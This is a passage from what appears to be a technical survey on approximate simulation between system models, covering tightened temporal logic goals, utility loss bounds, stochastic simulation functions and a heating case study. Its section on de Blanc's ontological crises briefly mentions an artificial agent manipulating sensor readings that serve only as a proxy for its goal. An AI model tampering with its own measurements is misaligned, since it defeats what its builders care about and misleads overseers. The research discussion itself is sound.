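The same problem affects "until" when two regions share a border. In another of their examples, the output must stay in [1, 2] until it reaches [0, 1). A run with two samples, 1 and 0.5, has degree 0.5, but the run fails the tightened goal for every positive ε because its first sample lies on the border.

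For a robot that moves continuously, tightening rules out goals such as "stay in the hall until you are in the kitchen" if the two rooms adjoin, because shrinking both rooms opens a gap at the doorway that the simple model can't cross. The goal "stay in the hall or kitchen, taken as one region, until you are in the kitchen" has the same meaning but leaves no gap. Merging adjoining regions in this way before tightening therefore avoids the problem.

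Fainekos and Pappas prove that the estimate equals the degree for a run that meets its goal if the formula is built from region names, with or without "not", using only "and" and "always". Such formulas cover ordinary safety goals.

### Corridors, points and lines

Even an exact robustness degree treats errors in all directions alike. Suppose the robot must drive through a straight corridor 1 metre wide, and the simple model's top speed is 0.3 metres per second. The precision is then 0.6 metres. Shrinking the corridor by that much from each side leaves no space, so the planner finds no way through.

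The real robot could still get between the walls. If the simple model drives straight down the middle at top speed, the interface makes the robot settle about 0.59 metres behind it on the same line, so the robot never comes near the walls. The tolerance bounds the robot's distance from the point it follows at 0.6 metres but does not specify whether the robot is behind or beside that point. Lowering the top speed to 0.2 metres per second reduces the tolerance to 0.4 metres, which leaves a strip 0.2 metres wide for the planner.

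If the robot must reach an exact point or stay exactly on a painted line, the target has no interior, so shrinking it by any positive ε, however small, leaves nothing. The goal has to become "within 5 centimetres of the point", which an ε of 4 centimetres can guarantee. A robot can still be required to avoid a point, because enlarging the point by ε gives a disc of radius ε.

### When failure on the simple model means something

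A failed search for a plan does not necessarily show that the full model cannot meet the goal. The interface guarantees only that the full model can follow the simple one. The search may have failed because the simple model is slower than the real robot, or because tightening the corridor eliminated it.

To prove that the full model cannot meet a goal, we need the opposite guarantee, that the simple model can follow the full one, and we must loosen the goal instead of tightening it. Loosening by ε enlarges the regions to be reached and shrinks those to be avoided. If the full model could meet the original goal, the simple model could follow it within ε and meet the loosened one. So if the simple model cannot meet the loosened goal, the full model cannot meet the original. With disturbances, this argument requires the alternating form of the relation.

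Approximate bisimulation gives both guarantees. Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, uses it to bound how far a controller designed on a finite model can fall short of the best one. For a safety goal, he compares controllers by the inputs they allow in each state. The best, called the maximal safety controller, allows every input that any safety controller would allow.

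Girard first computes the maximal controller of the finite model for the safe region shrunk by ε. In each real state, he then allows every input that this controller allows in some paired state of the finite model. The resulting controller keeps the real system in the original safe region. He proves two bounds on it:

1. It allows every input that the real system's maximal controller would allow if the safe region were shrunk by 2ε.
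2. Every input that the real system's maximal controller allows for the original region also appears in the controller obtained in the same way from the region enlarged by ε.

The first bound has a factor of 2 because the argument uses the tolerance twice. A controller that keeps the real system in the region shrunk by 2ε gives a controller that keeps the finite model in the region shrunk by ε. That second controller gives a third, which keeps the real system in the original region. In the earlier example, where x must stay between 0.15 and 0.85 and ε is 0.1, the search must succeed if some controller can keep x between 0.35 and 0.65.

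In that example, a controller that rounded the real state 0.40 to the nearest grid point had no input to apply. Girard's controller checks every grid point within ε of the real state, including 0.3125, where the input 1 is allowed. It does this without running a copy of the finite model.

He tests the method on the voltage converter from the discussion of switched systems. The current has to stay between 1.1 and 1.6 and the rescaled voltage between 5.4 and 5.9, with ε = 0.05. The finite model has 169,744 states in the shrunken region and 383,161 in the enlarged one. The two searches divide the real states into three groups. In some states, the controller from the shrunken region has a mode to apply, so the converter can stay in the region forever. In others, even the controller from the enlarged region allows no mode, so no controller can succeed. The remaining states are undecided.

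For goals that require reaching a target, Girard gives similar bounds on the shortest possible time to reach it. The tightened goal gives an upper bound and the loosened goal gives a lower bound.

A smaller ε usually makes the undecided group smaller. Girard notes that this requires slightly different goals to have only slightly different best controllers. Suppose a system starts at exactly 0.85 and its state never changes, and the goal is to stay between 0.15 and 0.85. The system meets the goal, but for every positive ε, its finite model may fail the tightened goal and pass the loosened one, so refining the grid may never show whether the system meets the original goal.

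Loosening can also fail when a goal is impossible only because of a wall less than 2ε thick. Shrinking the wall removes it completely, so the simple model can pass through where it stood, and the search cannot show that the goal is impossible.

### Robustness margins

The tolerance ε covers the difference between two models, but a real controller also faces sensor errors, delays and disturbances that neither model includes. Jun Liu and Necmiye Ozay allow for them by adding transitions to the finite model. They choose two margins, γ₁ and γ₂. For every step of the real system from x to x′, the finite model must also cover steps from any state within γ₁ of x to any state within γ₂ of x′. A controller that handles all these steps also handles errors within these margins.

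*Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (Liu, 2018) replaces the two margins with a single bound δ on a disturbance added to the next state at each step. The same δ can cover measurement errors. Let e be the largest measurement error and L the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference between two states. A wrong measurement shifts the predicted next state by at most L·e, and the next measurement adds at most e. The controller therefore works if δ is at least (L + 1)·e and we shrink the goal's regions by e. For a system that doubles differences at each step, a δ of 0.03 covers measurement errors of up to 0.01.

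Liu also shows when a failed search is informative for systems whose runs do not converge. Take any two disturbance bounds δ₁ < δ₂. He constructs a finite model with two properties:

- Every controller for the finite model gives one for the real system that tolerates disturbances up to δ₁.
- If the real system has a controller that tolerates disturbances up to δ₂, the finite model has a controller too.

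If some controller tolerates disturbances of 0.05, an algorithm can find one that tolerates 0.049. The regions also need an allowance, and both it and the gap between the two tolerances can be as small as we like. Liu's result covers every temporal logic goal without deadlines. It requires only that time is discrete, states and inputs stay in bounded, closed sets, and small changes in either have proportionally small effects on the next state.

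A failed search then proves that no controller tolerates disturbances of size δ₂, but one that works only without disturbances may still exist. Engineers would rarely want such a controller, since every real machine has some disturbance. The larger drawback is the amount of computation. The closer together δ₁ and δ₂ are, the finer the grid has to be, and Liu explicitly leaves the question of how much computation this takes to later work. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends the approach to random systems.

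### Deadlines

Fainekos and Pappas also allow operators with time limits, such as "eventually within 20 seconds". If the simulation relation compares outputs at equal times, these operators need no extra allowance. In the proof for "until", the full model reaches the region at the same moment t as the simple one, so it also meets any deadline the simple one meets.

Matching events can happen at slightly different times in systems that jump or under relations that tolerate different step lengths. The robustness degree does not cover such shifts because it measures only changes in value. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) distinguishes this spatial robustness from robustness to shifts in time.

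Suppose the full model may run up to 1 second ahead of or behind the simple model. To make sure the full model is in A at some moment between 10 and 20 seconds, we plan for the simple model to be there at some moment between 11 and 19. To make sure the full model stays in A from 10 to 20 seconds, we plan for the simple model to stay there from 9 to 21. In both cases we still have to shrink A by ε. If the timing tolerance is 0.01 seconds per step, a plan of 300 steps could run 3 seconds late, so a deadline of 60 seconds has to become 57.

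When the output moves at a limited speed, we can convert the time tolerance into distance. A point that moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second covers at most 0.1 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the full model follows it within 1 metre but up to 0.2 seconds early or late, the two are within 1.1 metres of each other at any given time. We can then shrink the regions by 1.1 metres and leave the deadlines unchanged. This doesn't work for an output that jumps, such as the velocity of a bouncing ball.

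Deadlines can also conflict with the tolerance ε. For the robot with inertia, ε is twice the top speed of the simple model, so a corridor 1 metre wide remains open only at speeds below 0.25 metres per second. Travelling 12 metres along it therefore takes more than 48 seconds. A deadline of 30 seconds would require 0.4 metres per second, at which ε is 0.8 metres and the corridor disappears. An interface that reacts twice as fast would halve ε to 0.4 metres and leave a strip 0.2 metres wide, but the robot would need an acceleration of up to 0.88 metres per second squared.

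## What remains of a goal stated as a cost or utility

A temporal logic formula only separates runs that meet a goal from runs that don't. Many goals, such as arriving early or keeping a room close to 20 degrees, rank runs instead. A utility function U gives every run a number, with higher numbers being better, and a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. How much utility can be lost within a tolerance ε depends on how sensitive U is to small changes in the outputs.

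### From one run to the best plan

Suppose the utility U depends only on the outputs, and changing every output by at most ε changes U by at most Lε, for some fixed number L. If the full model's outputs stay within ε of the simple model's, then the full model's utility is at most Lε lower than the simple model's. The robustness degree of a temporal logic goal is such a utility, with L = 1.

We also want to know how good the simple model's best plan is on the full model. Let the value of a controller be the lowest utility among its runs, and let Wₛ and W_f be the best values that controllers can achieve on the simple and full models, respectively. Assume that for every controller on either model, the other model has a controller each of whose runs stays within ε of some run of the first controller.

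The following derivation generalises a proof for finite time horizons by Tazaki and Imura, in *Finite Abstractions of Discrete-time Linear Systems and Its Application to Optimal Control*:

1. Carry the best controller of the simple model over to the full model. Its value there is at least Wₛ − Lε, so W_f ≥ Wₛ − Lε.
2. Carry the best controller of the full model over to the simple model. Its value there is at least W_f − Lε, so Wₛ ≥ W_f − Lε.
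3. The two best values therefore differ by at most Lε. The controller carried over in step 1 has a value of at least Wₛ − Lε, which is at least W_f − 2Lε.

If no controller achieves the best value exactly, the same argument works for controllers that come arbitrarily close to it.

The factor of 2 is needed because the simple model may overestimate one plan and underestimate another. In this example, L is 1 and ε is 0.1.

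| Plan | Utility on the simple model | Utility on the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Q | 1.09 | 1.19 |

Plan P has a higher utility than Q in the simple model, but its utility is 0.18 lower than Q's in the full model. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted utility tends to select plans whose utility the simple model overestimates.

We can often tighten the bound afterwards by simulating the chosen plan on the full model. If the plan's utility there is J, it falls short of the best by at most Wₛ + Lε − J. This bound is 0.20 for P, and would have been 0.06 if P had achieved a utility of 1.15.

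It is not enough for the derivation that two models have the same runs. Suppose a signal at the junction shows whether the workshop or the store needs the delivery cart's parcel, and the utility is 1 for the right destination and 0 for the wrong one. The cart that chooses its turn at the junction can always achieve 1, while the cart that has to pick a lane earlier can guarantee only 0, although both can produce the same records of places and signals.

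### When only one model can follow the other

With an interface, the full model can follow the simple one, but the simple model may not be able to follow the full one. The transferred controller then still achieves a value of at least Wₛ − Lε, but a far better controller may exist for the full model.

For example, let the utility be the distance the robot with inertia covers in 60 seconds. The simple model has a top speed of 0.2 metres per second, so it covers 12 metres, and with ε = 0.4 the robot covers at least 11.6 metres. If the real robot can accelerate at 0.219 metres per second squared up to a speed of 1 metre per second, it could cover almost 58 metres.

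If the simple model can follow the full one but not the reverse, we get an upper limit on what the full model can achieve, W_f ≤ Wₛ + Lε, but no guarantee for any particular plan. For example, a simple model with a top speed of 10 metres per second can cover 600 metres in a minute, but the real robot can't carry out that plan.

*S³* uses the forward simulation distance to check whether a finite model is sound, and the reverse distance to measure how conservative it is. The reverse distance is hard to optimise directly, so the method builds a smooth approximation of an upper bound on it and adjusts the grid by gradient-based optimisation.

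### Rewards that add up over time

Suppose a system earns a reward at every step, and the reward changes by at most 1 when the output changes by 1. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the reward t steps in the future by 0.99ᵗ. If every output is off by ε, the total changes by at most

ε·(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = ε/(1 − 0.99) = 100ε,

so L is 100. With ε = 0.01, a single run loses at most 1, and the transferred optimal controller falls short by at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so this is a small loss. But if the best and worst plans differ by less than 2, the guarantee gives no reason to prefer the transferred plan.

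The table gives L and the largest shortfall for several utilities when ε is 0.01.

| Utility | L | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average reward | 1 | 0.02 |
| Discounted reward, factor 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| Discounted reward, factor 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total reward over 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 20 |
| Length of the path over 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 40 |

The path length has the largest L because the full model may move back and forth around the simple one. Each step can be up to 2ε longer or shorter than the simple model's step, even if the paths look almost the same. No finite L exists for a total without discounting or a time limit.

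These bounds assume that the error stays at ε forever. If the error starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 10 percent at every step, a run with discount factor 0.99 loses at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99·0.9), or about 0.09 instead of 1. A simulation function that decays can therefore give a much tighter bound on utility than a constant ε.

### Thresholds and constraints

Some utilities have no finite L. Suppose the utility is 1 if a thermometer never reads above 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. Two thermometers start at 15 degrees, and one settles at 20 while the other settles at 20.01. The first has utility 1 and the second has utility 0. The utilities would still differ by 1 if the second thermometer settled only 10⁻¹² degrees above 20.

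One remedy is to tighten the threshold by ε, as for regions. Another is to replace the sudden drop with a gradual one. If the utility is 1 up to a highest reading of 19.9 and falls linearly to 0 at 20, then L is 10, and an error of ε = 0.01 lowers a run's utility by at most 0.1. A ramp half as wide would double this bound. The ramp is appropriate only if a reading of 19.95 is worse than one of 19.9. If the threshold is a legal limit, for example, the ramp only helps keep the system away from it.

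Thresholds matter especially for optimal plans, which often follow the boundary of a constraint. If it is colder outside, the plan that uses the least energy to keep a room at 18 degrees or more holds it at exactly 18, where any error that makes the room colder violates the constraint. A plan chosen without regard to energy use might leave a margin of a degree, but optimisation removes this margin because maintaining it takes energy.

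Putting a margin back may cause a small loss or a very large one. If it is 10 degrees outside and heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference, holding the room at 18.1 degrees instead of 18 takes 1.25 percent more energy. But if a robot's shortest route leads through a door 0.7 metres wide and ε is 0.4 metres, a margin of ε on each side rules out that route. The loss then depends on the length of the detour and is not bounded by Lε.

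### Guarantees for optimal control

Tazaki and Imura (2008) handle constraints by changing what they compare the result with. Their cost is a sum over a fixed number of steps and may depend on the inputs as well as the outputs, so they require matching steps to have inputs within a tolerance εᵤ of each other and outputs within a tolerance ε_y. Without the input tolerance, two models could follow the same path while one used much more fuel.

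They solve the problem on a finite model with all constraints shrunk by these tolerances. The full model then follows the solution and satisfies the original constraints. Its cost is at most

2(Lᵤεᵤ + L_yε_y)

above the best cost of the full model under constraints shrunk by twice the tolerances. Here Lᵤ and L_y add up the largest slopes of the cost at each step. The comparison with tighter constraints is essential, since the best plan under the original ones may use a door that the tolerance closes.

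Their finite model also covers unstable linear systems that feedback can stabilise. Matching inputs may differ slightly, so feedback can steer the models back toward each other. The earlier grid constructions used equal inputs and therefore relied on the system's own contraction.

The time needed to reach a target is another cost with a threshold, because a run that just misses the target may need a long time to return. Mazo and Tabuada (2010), in *Symbolic Approximate Time-Optimal Control*, get around this by changing the target instead of bounding the change in time. They search a finite model twice:

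- For the upper bound, they shrink the target and assume that every uncertain step has the worst possible outcome.
- For the lower bound, they enlarge the target and let the controller choose the outcome of every uncertain step.

The full model's shortest possible time lies between the two results if the model is deterministic. Otherwise, only the upper bound is guaranteed to hold.

The test case for the method is a point that moves along a line with controllable acceleration. The goal is to bring both its position and velocity to within 1 of zero. The finite model has ε = 0.15 and a time step of 1 second. For comparison, the table includes a continuous-time controller that is optimal for reaching exactly zero.

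| Starting position and velocity | Lower bound | Continuous-time controller | Finite-model controller | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5.85 and 5.85 | 9 s | 11.60 s | 13 s | 29 s |
| 3 and 0 | 2 s | 2.53 s | 3 s | 7 s |

The controller performs much better than its guarantee. Mazo and Tabuada explain that the upper bound assumes the worst outcome at every step, while the running controller measures where the point is and chooses its next input accordingly.

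Girard obtains tighter theoretical results by requiring approximate bisimulation. In each real state, his controller applies the input of the paired state in the finite model that has the shortest remaining time. He proves that the real system reaches the original target at least as fast as the best controller would if the target and the safe region were both shrunk by 2ε.

If a point approaches a large target at 0.2 metres per second, shrinking the target by 0.1 metres on every side adds half a second to the time the point takes to reach it. A target less than 0.2 metres wide disappears when shrunk by this amount, so the theorem gives no bound on the time.

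Girard applies this to the voltage converter with ε = 0.1. The target range is 0.5 wide for both the current and the rescaled voltage, so tightening narrows it to 0.3 and loosening widens it to 0.7. The search for the tightened goal covers 674,041 states and takes 94 rounds, and the search for the loosened goal covers 1,520,289 states and takes 66 rounds. The two bounds approach the true shortest time as ε shrinks, if this time depends continuously on the goal. Girard notes that Mazo and Tabuada's bounds, which rest on weaker assumptions, are not guaranteed to do so.

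Reissig and Rungger (2017), in *Symbolic Optimal Control*, prove convergence for a wider class of costs, including the time to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. They represent a hard constraint by an infinite cost. A finite model gives an upper bound on the best worst-case cost, and this bound converges to the true value as the grid becomes finer. The best worst-case cost may be discontinuous, but under their assumptions a small change in the starting state can only make it jump down, not up. The theorem does not give the grid spacing needed for a given accuracy, but the upper bound is valid for every grid.

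Other work compares costs through the relation itself. *Abstraction-Refinement Based Optimal Control with Regular Objectives* (2015) adds costs to the alternating simulation relation, so that the best cost in the more abstract model is an upper bound on the best cost in the less abstract one. *On symbolic optimal control via approximate simulation relations* (2013) gives lower and upper bounds on the best achievable cost and combines them with temporal logic goals.

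When a strict requirement and a cost conflict, one can first find all inputs that meet the requirement and then choose the one with the lowest cost. Mazo and Tabuada do this for a vehicle that has to reach a target quickly without hitting obstacles. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to random systems. Each action of its finite model represents a set of real inputs, and an online optimiser picks the lowest-cost sequence from these sets. This lowers the cost in the paper's experiments and only slightly reduces the guaranteed probability of meeting the goal.

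### Goals about hidden quantities

All these bounds require the utility to depend only on quantities that the relation keeps close. For example, when c = 0 in the two-variable model from the discussion of exact matching, x₂ has no effect on the output x₁. The one-variable model with z = x₁ then matches it exactly, so ε is zero. The full state (1, 0.2) meets the goal of starting with x₂ below 0.5, but (1, 0.9) does not. Both states correspond to z = 1, so no rule stated in terms of z can separate them, and the goal has no counterpart in the simple model.

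We can make x₂ part of the output, but the simple model then has to reproduce it too and cannot be as simple. Sometimes the simulation function already limits a quantity that is not in the output. For example, the robot with inertia has only its position as output, but its simulation function also depends on its velocity. If the simple model has a top speed of 0.2 metres per second and α = 100, keeping this function at or below 0.4 ensures that the robot never exceeds about 0.201 metres per second, so a speed limit of 0.21 is safe.

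In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when a hidden variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. They consider two probabilistic models that make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them by different hidden variables. In each model, the observations are independent given the hidden variable. They prove that the first model's hidden variable is a function of the second's, whichever hidden variable the second model uses, exactly when each observation alone determines the first model's variable.

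The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because it can be determined from any large portion of the gas. The variable x₂ above fails the condition because the output contains no information about it. The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated, in the sense that little uncertainty remains about the hidden variable. This does not bound utility, because a translation that is almost always right can still be wrong in the case where the most is at stake.

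### Carrying a utility function to a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what an artificial agent should do when it replaces its model of the world and its utility function refers to states of the old one. His example is an agent that has to maintain a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to evaluate a state.

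One solution is to define the utility on the agent's sensor readings, which every new model must still predict. The bounds above cover this case. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, and the agent may manipulate the readings, which are only a proxy for it. The builders face a similar limit, since a training objective cannot depend directly on anything they don't observe, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

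De Blanc instead translates states. His models have finitely many hidden states, and each action leads to a next state with given probabilities. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states under that distribution.

To choose φ, he introduces a map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair of maps that makes each model predict the other as well as possible. For each state of the new model and each action, he translates the state into the old model, takes one step there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. He does the same with the models exchanged, and also compares their predicted sensor readings. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. The best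 maps minimise the sum of these divergences over all states and actions.

In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs of a simple search match each new end with the same old end, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell corresponds to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

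De Blanc's method gives a sensible answer in this example, but the Lε bound gives no useful information. After three steps to the right from the left end, the old model predicts the right end and the new one doesn't. If different readings are a distance of 1 apart, ε is 1. With a reward of 1 for every step at the right end and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 100, the largest possible total. The agent actually arrives one step later than expected, which reduces its total from about 97 to 96.

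But the example is easy because the agent can detect the right end, so the same utility function could have been written in terms of sensor readings and would then need no translation. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the published map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. This is plausible, since the old third cell was next to the right end, but it would be just as plausible to interpret the old goal as standing in the third cell from the left.

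De Blanc does not bound the loss of utility, and he calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. A bound would have to account for how errors build up over many steps. It would suffice that translating a state and then taking a step gives nearly the same probabilities as taking the step first and then translating. If the two results never differed by more than 0.001 in the probability of any event, the error after t steps of a fixed plan would be at most 0.001·t. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward would be off by at most 9.9.

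The corridor maps are far from meeting this condition. Stepping right from the new second cell leads to the middle cell, and translating that gives the old second and third cells with about equal probability. Translating first and then stepping right gives the old third cell with certainty, so the two results differ by about one half.

Even a map with zero mismatch may not preserve a utility function. Suppose the old and new models are identical and contain two rooms that look the same to the agent, with one action to stay and another to switch rooms. The utility is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. The map that leaves both rooms in place and the map that swaps them both have zero mismatch, but with the swap the agent would choose to stay forever in the room with utility 0. An exact bisimulation relation can also swap the rooms. A sensor that distinguishes the rooms would rule out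 the swap for both the map and the relation.

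## Random systems and tolerances in probability

The guarantees so far assume that every disturbance stays within known limits, but random noise is often unbounded. Gaussian noise, for example, can exceed any fixed limit.

Let a full model be x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the noise w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and independent from step to step. The simple model z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + u(t) omits the noise, and each model's output is its state. The error e = x − z obeys e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t), and its standard deviation settles at about 0.115. The error is larger than 0.5 at about one step in 67,000, so a short test would probably miss these errors. But over unlimited time the error is certain to exceed any fixed bound, so the simple model has no finite precision ε.

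There are two main ways to weaken the guarantee. One bounds the probability that the outputs ever differ by more than ε. The other allows a small probability δ, at each step, that the states of the two models stop satisfying the simulation relation.

### Functions that decrease on average

Julius and Pappas (2009) introduced stochastic simulation functions in *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, for systems that evolve continuously with random noise and random jumps. Abate (2011), in *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes*, restates the definition in discrete time. A function V of a pair of states, never negative, is a stochastic simulation function of A by B if:

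1. V is at least the square of the output difference.
2. For every input of A, B has an input such that the expected value of V after the next step is at most its present value.

A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale. V may rise on some runs, but large rises have to be rare. To see how rare, let V start at V₀ and stop the process as soon as V reaches some level c. The expected value of the stopped process never rises either, so after any number of steps it is at most V₀. Let p be the probability that V has reached c by then. The stopped value is at least c with probability p and is never negative, so its expected value is at least c·p. Therefore p ≤ V₀/c. This holds for any number of steps, so it holds for all time. Setting c = ε² gives

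probability that the outputs ever differ by ε or more ≤ V₀/ε².

With 90 percent confidence, the outputs always stay within √(10·V₀) of each other. The bound is √(20·V₀) for 95 percent confidence and √(1000·V₀) for 99.9 percent, which is ten times the 90 percent bound.

Suppose the noise is proportional to the state, so that x(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.2w(t))·x(t), where w now has standard deviation 1. The simple model is z(t+1) = 0.5z(t). We try V = e² + m·x², where e = x − z. The expected next value of V is 0.25e² + (0.04 + 0.29m)·x², which is at most V if m is at least 0.04/0.71, or about 0.056. If we use this smallest m and both models start at 1, V₀ is 0.056, and the probability that they ever differ by 0.5 or more is at most 23 percent. The actual probability is about 1.6 percent.

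No such V exists for the example with constant noise, because the error there is certain to exceed every ε, while a finite V₀ would make V₀/ε² less than 1 for a large enough ε. In the linear systems for which Julius and Pappas compute V, the noise and the jumps scale with the state, so they shrink as the state approaches zero.

The bound also limits the risk that A enters an unsafe set. If A enters the set, then either B enters the same set enlarged by ε, or the outputs of A and B differ by more than ε at some time. The worst-case risk for A is therefore at most the worst-case risk for B with the enlarged set, plus V₀/ε². A larger ε reduces V₀/ε² but usually raises the risk for B.

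Randomness also complicates the order of choice. Julius and Pappas describe it as a third player that could move before, between or after the two systems' choices of input. They let it move last, mainly because this makes computation easier, so B has to choose its input before that step's noise is known. Finding V still means solving a game between the two inputs, so they leave the inputs out of their computations. For linear systems, they can then find V by solving linear matrix inequalities, as in the case without noise.

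They test this on a six-variable system that jumps every two seconds on average. They simplify it in three separate ways, dropping either two of the variables, the continuous noise or the jumps. They judge the resulting 75 percent bounds not very tight, but of the right order of magnitude. In another example, a single oscillator replaces a chain of 21 modes whose frequencies gradually rise, and the 90 percent bounds look fairly tight. This replacement also removes the modes, which was not possible under the four conditions for hybrid systems.

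*Performance assessment and design of abstracted models for stochastic hybrid systems* (2014) argues that a suitable V is hard to find outside a few linear classes, and that the true probability may be much smaller than the bound, as in the example above. Abate describes a sampling method that avoids both problems. It simulates many pairs of runs, discards a chosen fraction with the largest differences, and uses the largest remaining difference as ε. The method requires no assumptions about the equations, but its result covers only a finite time and holds only with some statistical confidence, and it does not yet extend to systems with inputs.

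### Coupling two random steps

To compare two random steps directly, we have to decide how to pair their outcomes. Suppose one coin lands tails with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. If we toss them separately, they disagree half the time. Instead, we can draw one random number between 0 and 1 and let the first coin land tails if the number is below 0.50, and the second if it is below 0.51. Each coin keeps the same probability of tails, but they disagree only 1 percent of the time.

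Such a joint distribution, which leaves each of the two distributions unchanged, is called a coupling. In *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016) use couplings to extend a relation R between states to a relation between distributions, which they call a δ-lifting of R. The δ-lifting relates two distributions if some coupling of them produces a pair in R with probability at least 1 − δ. If R is equality, the two coins are related with δ = 0.01.

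The full model then simulates the simple one with tolerances ε and δ if there is a relation R such that:

1. Paired states have outputs within ε of each other.
2. For every pair and every input of the simple model, the interface gives an input of the full model for which the two distributions over next states are related up to δ.
3. The distributions over initial states are related up to δ.

The interface may be random. If the full model has less noise than the simple one and its inputs give enough control over its state, the interface can add noise through those inputs so that the two distributions match exactly.

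In the example with constant noise, we can choose δ = 0.001 and then compute ε. The noise has absolute value at most 0.329 with probability 0.999. As long as the noise stays within this limit, an error of at most 0.658 remains at most 0.658, because 0.5 · 0.658 + 0.329 = 0.658. The full model therefore simulates the noise-free one with ε = 0.658 and δ = 0.001.

Haesaert and colleagues reach such results in two stages. They first compare the full model with one whose noise never exceeds the limit, which requires only δ. They then compare that model with the noise-free one, which requires only ε. Along a chain of models, the values of ε and of δ each add up.

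### Running the controller

In the earlier scheme for carrying over a controller, the simple model runs on a computer independently of the machine. This no longer works if the simple model is random, because independent noise would drive the two apart, just as two separately tossed coins often disagree. Haesaert and colleagues therefore let the machine move first:

1. The controller chooses an input for the simple model from that model's current state.
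2. The interface turns it into an input for the full model.
3. The machine moves at random, and the controller measures its new state.
4. The computer draws the simple model's new state from the coupling, given the measured state.

Suppose the full model is the coin that lands tails with probability 0.51. If it lands tails, the computer makes the other coin land tails with probability 0.50/0.51, or about 98 percent. If it lands heads, the computer makes the other coin land heads too.

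This continues as long as the pair of states stays in R. If the pair leaves R, a recovery controller takes over. Such runs count as failures, so the guarantee holds whatever the recovery controller does.

### How the two tolerances build up

Let the task be any set of acceptable output records up to step N, and let p be the probability that the simple model completes the task after we tighten it by ε, as we did for regions. If the simple model succeeds and the states remain paired throughout, the full model completes the original task. The states remain paired with probability at least (1 − δ)^(N+1), because the pairing can fail at the start and at each of the N steps. So the full model succeeds with probability at least p − γ, where γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1).

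Haesaert and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which loosens the task and adds γ. But the bound applies only to the controller carried over from the simple model, so another controller for the full model might do better.

As in systems without randomness, contraction reduces old errors at every step, so the output tolerance does not have to grow with time. But a run that loses the pairing once counts as lost from then on, so the guaranteed probability that the states are still paired falls with each step. At δ = 0.001, that probability after 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 percent.

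The table gives both tolerances for the example with constant noise, when the two models start from the same state.

| δ per step | ε | Still paired after 10 steps | Still paired after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | at least 90% | at least 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | at least 99% | at least 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.78 | at least 99.9% | at least 90% |
| 0.00001 | 0.88 | at least 99.99% | at least 99% |

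Large Gaussian values are rare, so a slightly larger ε allows a much smaller δ. For a long task, the larger ε is usually the better choice, unless it closes a corridor or removes a target.

The 37 percent is only a lower bound. In this example, the probability that the error exceeds 0.66 within 1,000 steps is below 0.01 percent. The bound is very loose because it covers the worst case, in which the error is already at its limit before every step and the noise is most likely to push it out.

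For other systems the bound is exact. If a channel loses each message with probability 0.001, it delivers 1,000 messages without a loss 37 percent of the time, while a perfect channel always does. Two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501 also have δ = 0.001, but the bound is again far too loose. The probability of any event that depends on 1,000 tosses differs between them by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Proving this requires coupling whole records of tosses instead of single tosses. A controller can't use such a coupling, because it has to act before the later tosses happen. The simulation distance can exceed the language distance for a similar reason.

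### An office building

In Haesaert and colleagues' main case study, a heater has to keep the air temperature in an office within 0.5 degrees of its planned value for 30 minutes, divided into six five-minute steps. The noise comes from sunshine, errors in the weather forecast and the body heat of ten people. The full model has five variables, too many for the verification software to give a tight guarantee directly.

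They construct four simpler models with one or two variables and choose one of the two-variable models. For δ = 0.01 its precision ε is about 0.2 degrees, so the simple model has to stay within 0.2986 degrees of the planned value instead of 0.5. The probability that it does, computed on a grid of 26 million points, is 0.8412 with an error of at most 0.0983, so it is at least 0.7429. Over six steps γ is 0.0585, and subtracting this gives a lower bound of 0.6844 for the full model.

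The full model stayed within the 0.5 degrees in 99.9 percent of 100,000 simulated runs, about 31 percentage points above the guarantee. The largest part of this gap, about 14 points, comes from ε, because the full model stayed within the tightened range in 86 percent of the runs. The grid accounts for roughly 12 more points and δ for the remaining 6. Here a finer grid or a smaller ε would narrow the gap more than a smaller δ.

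### Multiplying instead of subtracting

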